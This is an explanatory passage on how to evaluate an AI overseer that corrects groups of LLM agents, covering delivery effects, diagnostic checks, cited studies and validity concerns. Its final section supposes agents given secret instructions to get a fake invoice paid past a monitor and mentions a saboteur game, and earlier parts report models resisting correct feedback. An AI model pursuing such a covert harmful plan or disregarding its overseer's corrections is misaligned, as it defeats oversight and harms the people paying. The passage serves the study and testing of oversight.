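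The overall gain is 38 − 20 = 18 percentage points. In medical trials this is called the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned to a treatment whether or not they received it. Where the correction reached the agents, the gain is 60 − 20 = 40 points. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* describes a trial that tracked each step of its programme partly to learn about this second kind of effect, on people who were actually treated.

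Without the group that had no overseer, we might credit the overseer with all 38 recoveries. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) shows how large this mistake can be. In a set of naturalistic cases, models had to improve existing responses. A large model resolved 89% of the issues when it had the user's feedback and 70% when it didn't. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. The small model gained more from feedback, but an observer who saw only the rates with feedback would conclude that the large model did.

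The 40-point figure rests on the assumption that delivery is unrelated to difficulty, so that the 45 discussions that received the correction would have recovered 20% of the time without it. This can easily be false, because hard discussions tend to run longer, and a harness that drops old messages will lose more corrections in long discussions.

For example, suppose that without an overseer, 16 of the 45 discussions would have recovered, but only four of the other 55. With the correction, 27 of the 45 recover, and the others stay at four. Comparing the 60% recovery rate among the 45 with the overall rate of 20% without an overseer still gives a gain of 40 points, but the true gain is 11 out of 45, or 24 points.

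Random assignment allows a calculation that avoids this assumption. If an undelivered correction changes nothing, the whole difference between the two groups of 100 must come from the discussions in which delivery succeeded. With $R_1$ and $R_0$ as the recovery rates with and without an overseer and $d$ as the share of corrections delivered, the gain where delivered is

$$\frac{R_1 - R_0}{d}.$$

In the original example this is 0.18/0.45, or 40 points. In the example with unequal difficulty, 31 discussions recover in all, and the formula correctly gives 0.11/0.45, or 24 points.

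A weakness of this method is that a correction can have an effect without reaching every agent. In the first valve-buying run, one agent received the correction and changed its vote. Researchers have to decide before the runs whether to count such a correction as delivered. They also shouldn't compare runs by whether agents acted on the correction instead of whether it was delivered, since the agents that act on it may include those that were about to find the error themselves.

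Even with 200 discussions, the 95% margin of error is about ±12 points for the overall gain and ±27 points for the gain where delivered. The equal rates of 20% in the table are reassuring, but with 55 discussions the true rate could be from about 12% to 32%.

If the assumption about difficulty holds, perfect delivery would raise recoveries from 38 to about 60. Repairing the harness will help less if delivery fails more often in harder discussions.

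### Checks that separate the explanations

Five checks can narrow down where a correction failed. All of them except logging require extra runs, which should start from the same point as the original run.

| Check | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exact context of every call | The correction is missing when the agent decides | The harness lost it or never delivered it |
| Ask the agent to restate the correction | It can't, although the text is in its prompt | The message was unclear, or the agent didn't use that part of its context |
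| | It can, but it acted otherwise | The agent was unresponsive or had no means of acting |
| Put a correction that researchers know to be right into every prompt | The group recovers | The fault was in the overseer's advice or in delivery |
| | The group doesn't recover | The agents or the outcome measure are at fault |
| Send an irrelevant message instead | Recovery rises as much as with the real correction | The interruption helped, not the advice |
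| Make the change directly instead of advising it | This works where advice didn't | The agents weren't acting on the advice |
| | This doesn't work either | The correction was wrong, another error remains, or the measure misses the change |

The log comes first because the interpretation of the other checks depends on it. If the original correction was in every prompt and a correct one supplied by the researchers works better, the overseer's advice was the problem. If the original never reached the agents, the same result may only show that delivery matters.

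*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to the check with a correct message. A model had up to ten attempts at a question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, wrote feedback without revealing it. Each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and feedback. This setup nearly guarantees the first four steps, yet every model stopped short of what it could have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15% to 25% below that level.

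Jiang and colleagues then had a model sort the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, had still not corrected on four of their datasets. The sorting model attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. But on one set of multiple-choice questions, it attributed about 30% to poor feedback, so an overseer can know the right answer and still give bad advice. A few other errors came from problems such as a correct answer in the wrong format, which is a failure at step 6.

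Jiang and colleagues call the main category "feedback resistance", which suggests unwillingness, but some of these models may have been unable to apply the feedback. No model exceeded 20% when multiplying under unfamiliar rules. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The same experiments partly control for the content of the message. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 46.7% when told only that its answer was wrong and 73.3% with detailed feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 85.9% and 96.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so ten attempts and the word "wrong" are almost enough to find the answer by elimination. An unrelated message, like the unrelated reasoning that Bertalanič and Fortuna gave their agents, would be a stricter control because "wrong" is still useful information.

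Checking whether agents followed an instruction needs care. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model diagnose failed runs, edit a supervising agent's plan or one of its instructions to the other agents, and replay the rest of the run three times. It also checked whether the agents had followed the edited instruction. Depending on the dataset, 29% to 67% of the trials were inconclusive, often because the agents had not followed it. In those cases, a failed replay didn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

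Two of the cases reported by Ma and colleagues look alike because an agent received an instruction and the run still failed. In one, the diagnosing model wrongly concluded that a web-browsing agent had failed to open a data file and told it to do so. The agent followed the instruction, but it had already opened the file in the original run. In the other, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a paper. It had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page, so a more forceful instruction would not have helped. After Ma and colleagues gave it a scrolling tool and repaired its handling of PDF files, edits of the same kind solved this case and two others.

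Ma and colleagues' method turned 49% of failed trials on a set of mathematics problems into successes. Some of those trials might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the main results don't include replays with no edit for comparison.

For the valve buyers, one could make the change directly by writing €9.90 into the task description. Jiang and colleagues tried a milder version, in which models generated 25 answers and those that had already proved wrong were discarded. Accuracy rose but stayed below the target. Repeating old answers was evidently part of the problem, though some of the gain may have come from drawing more answers.

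### Whether the test measures oversight

A test can follow all these steps and still support the wrong conclusion. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute guide for organisations that control all the agents they use, describes five kinds of validity. Together they cover whether an assessment measures what it is meant to measure and whether the results justify the decisions that follow. They apply to tests of an overseer as follows.

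*Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures the right thing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a mistake here: judging coordination by counting messages that express agreement. Counting agents' thanks as evidence that they used a correction would be the same mistake. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the relevant cases, such as long discussions in which the harness has to drop messages. *Criterion validity* is whether scores agree with a trusted standard, for example whether overseers that do well in tests also prevent costly purchases later.

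*External validity* concerns whether a result holds in other settings. An overseer that corrects three agents in a five-round discussion may not be able to correct thirty agents that work for a week. *Consequential validity* concerns the harm that follows from a wrong conclusion. If a company removes a good overseer because of a delivery fault, it loses the overseer's protection without fixing the fault.

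Reid and colleagues warn that agents' explanations may not reflect how they reached a decision, so an agent may restate the freight charge correctly and still give a misleading account of why it chose Arden. They also recommend comparing groups with single agents. If a single agent given the freight correction nearly always chooses Belmont and a group given the same correction usually doesn't, the problem is the discussion, not the wording of the advice.

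Their warning about pilot projects is especially relevant here because people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide coordination faults. Someone who notices that the quality agent hasn't responded may paste the freight message into its next prompt by hand. After the launch nobody does this, so an overseer that worked well in the pilot seems to get worse.

Knowing the outcome can also bias the diagnosis, as the labelling of failed debates suggested. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, avoided this in a medical trial by analysing the programme's implementation before they knew its results. They correctly predicted that patients' experience would improve but their quality of life would not. Before looking at the final answers, researchers who study agents could similarly record which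 corrections arrived and predict which groups would recover.

### The case against blaming the group

A company that pays for an overseer wants fewer bad purchases. In the worked example, it got an improvement of 18 points and no benefit from the other 22. An overseer that can't get the agents to respond to its advice has failed in practice, however good that advice would have been.

Whether a correction reaches the agents also depends partly on the overseer's skill. A good overseer checks whether the agents have used its message and, if they haven't, sends a shorter version before the vote. Suppose the overseer in the example sends every correction twice, and the harness loses each copy independently with a probability of 55%. The chance that at least one copy arrives is 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. If discussions recover 60% of the time when a correction arrives and 20% of the time when none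 does, 48 of 100 discussions recover instead of 38, with no change to the harness. Repetition wouldn't help if the harness always sent messages about price to the price agent alone.

The trial that Mann and colleagues studied supports this view. It involved 1,546 patients with several long-term conditions in 33 British general practices. Practices in the treatment group were supposed to give each patient two comprehensive reviews, but only 49% of the patients received both and 30% received part of what was planned. Quality of life did not improve. The programme's design had contributed to the incomplete delivery. Staff had little training in planning care together with patients, and many saw no value in a second full review within a year. Mann and colleagues concluded that the implementation and the programme had both failed, and that the two failures were linked. An overseer's design can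 likewise prevent agents from using its advice, for example if its messages are too long for their contexts or arrive after the group has voted.

Health researchers also disagree about where to draw this line. According to *Focusing on fidelity*, some count only delivery as fidelity and question whether receipt and enactment belong. By that definition, an overseer's correction is properly implemented once it reaches the prompt, and agents' failure to use it is evidence against the approach itself.

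Blaming the group can also make it impossible to show that an overseer is bad, since its defenders can attribute each failure to lost messages or stubborn agents. Researchers can prevent this by stating in advance what they expect to see if the explanation is right. In the worked example, if lost messages are the main problem, repairing delivery should raise recoveries from 38 towards 60. If recoveries stay near 38, lost messages were not the main problem.

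The relevant figure for deciding whether to use the system as it stands is therefore 18 points, while the figure of 40 is useful for deciding what to repair. Responsibility for a lost message depends on what the overseer could see and do. If the harness reported that only one agent had the correction and the overseer could have resent it, the overseer shares the blame. If the overseer had no such report and no other channel, the developer has to fix the harness.

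### When weak agents make an overseer look strong

The opposite mistake is to credit an overseer when the agents' own incompetence prevented the harm. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* discusses programmes that work for reasons other than the ones their designers had in mind. A group of agents with a harmful plan may fail because one forgets its role, as GPT-5.1 may have done in the saboteur game, or because they never agree on who should act. An overseer watching them can then appear to have stopped them.

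Suppose agents have secret instructions to get a fake invoice paid, and researchers run the task 100 times under each of four conditions. These numbers are also invented.

| Agents | Fake invoice paid, no overseer | Fake invoice paid, with overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Often lose their instructions | 6 | 5 |
| Keep their instructions | 70 | 60 |

With the forgetful agents, the developer could truthfully report that 95% of attempts failed under oversight. But 94% also failed without it, and the difference of one run could easily be chance. Once the developer improves the agents' memory, perhaps only to make them better at their ordinary work, 60 attempts succeed under the same overseer. The overseer then prevents only about one in seven of the payments that would otherwise go through.

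Counting the overseer's alarms doesn't show whether it stopped a harmful plan or the plan collapsed on its own. The overseer may raise an alarm in 40 of the runs with forgetful agents, each time after the plan had collapsed. These alarms may be correct, since the agents did have a harmful plan, but they prevented nothing.

Forgetful agents can also make a good overseer look ineffective. If only six attempts in 100 would succeed without an overseer, a perfect overseer can prevent at most six, and a study of this size would have trouble distinguishing it from a useless one. A fair test needs agents that can carry out the harmful task when nobody intervenes. Researchers can confirm this in runs without an overseer, or script the harmful action so that it doesn't depend on the agents' memory or coordination.
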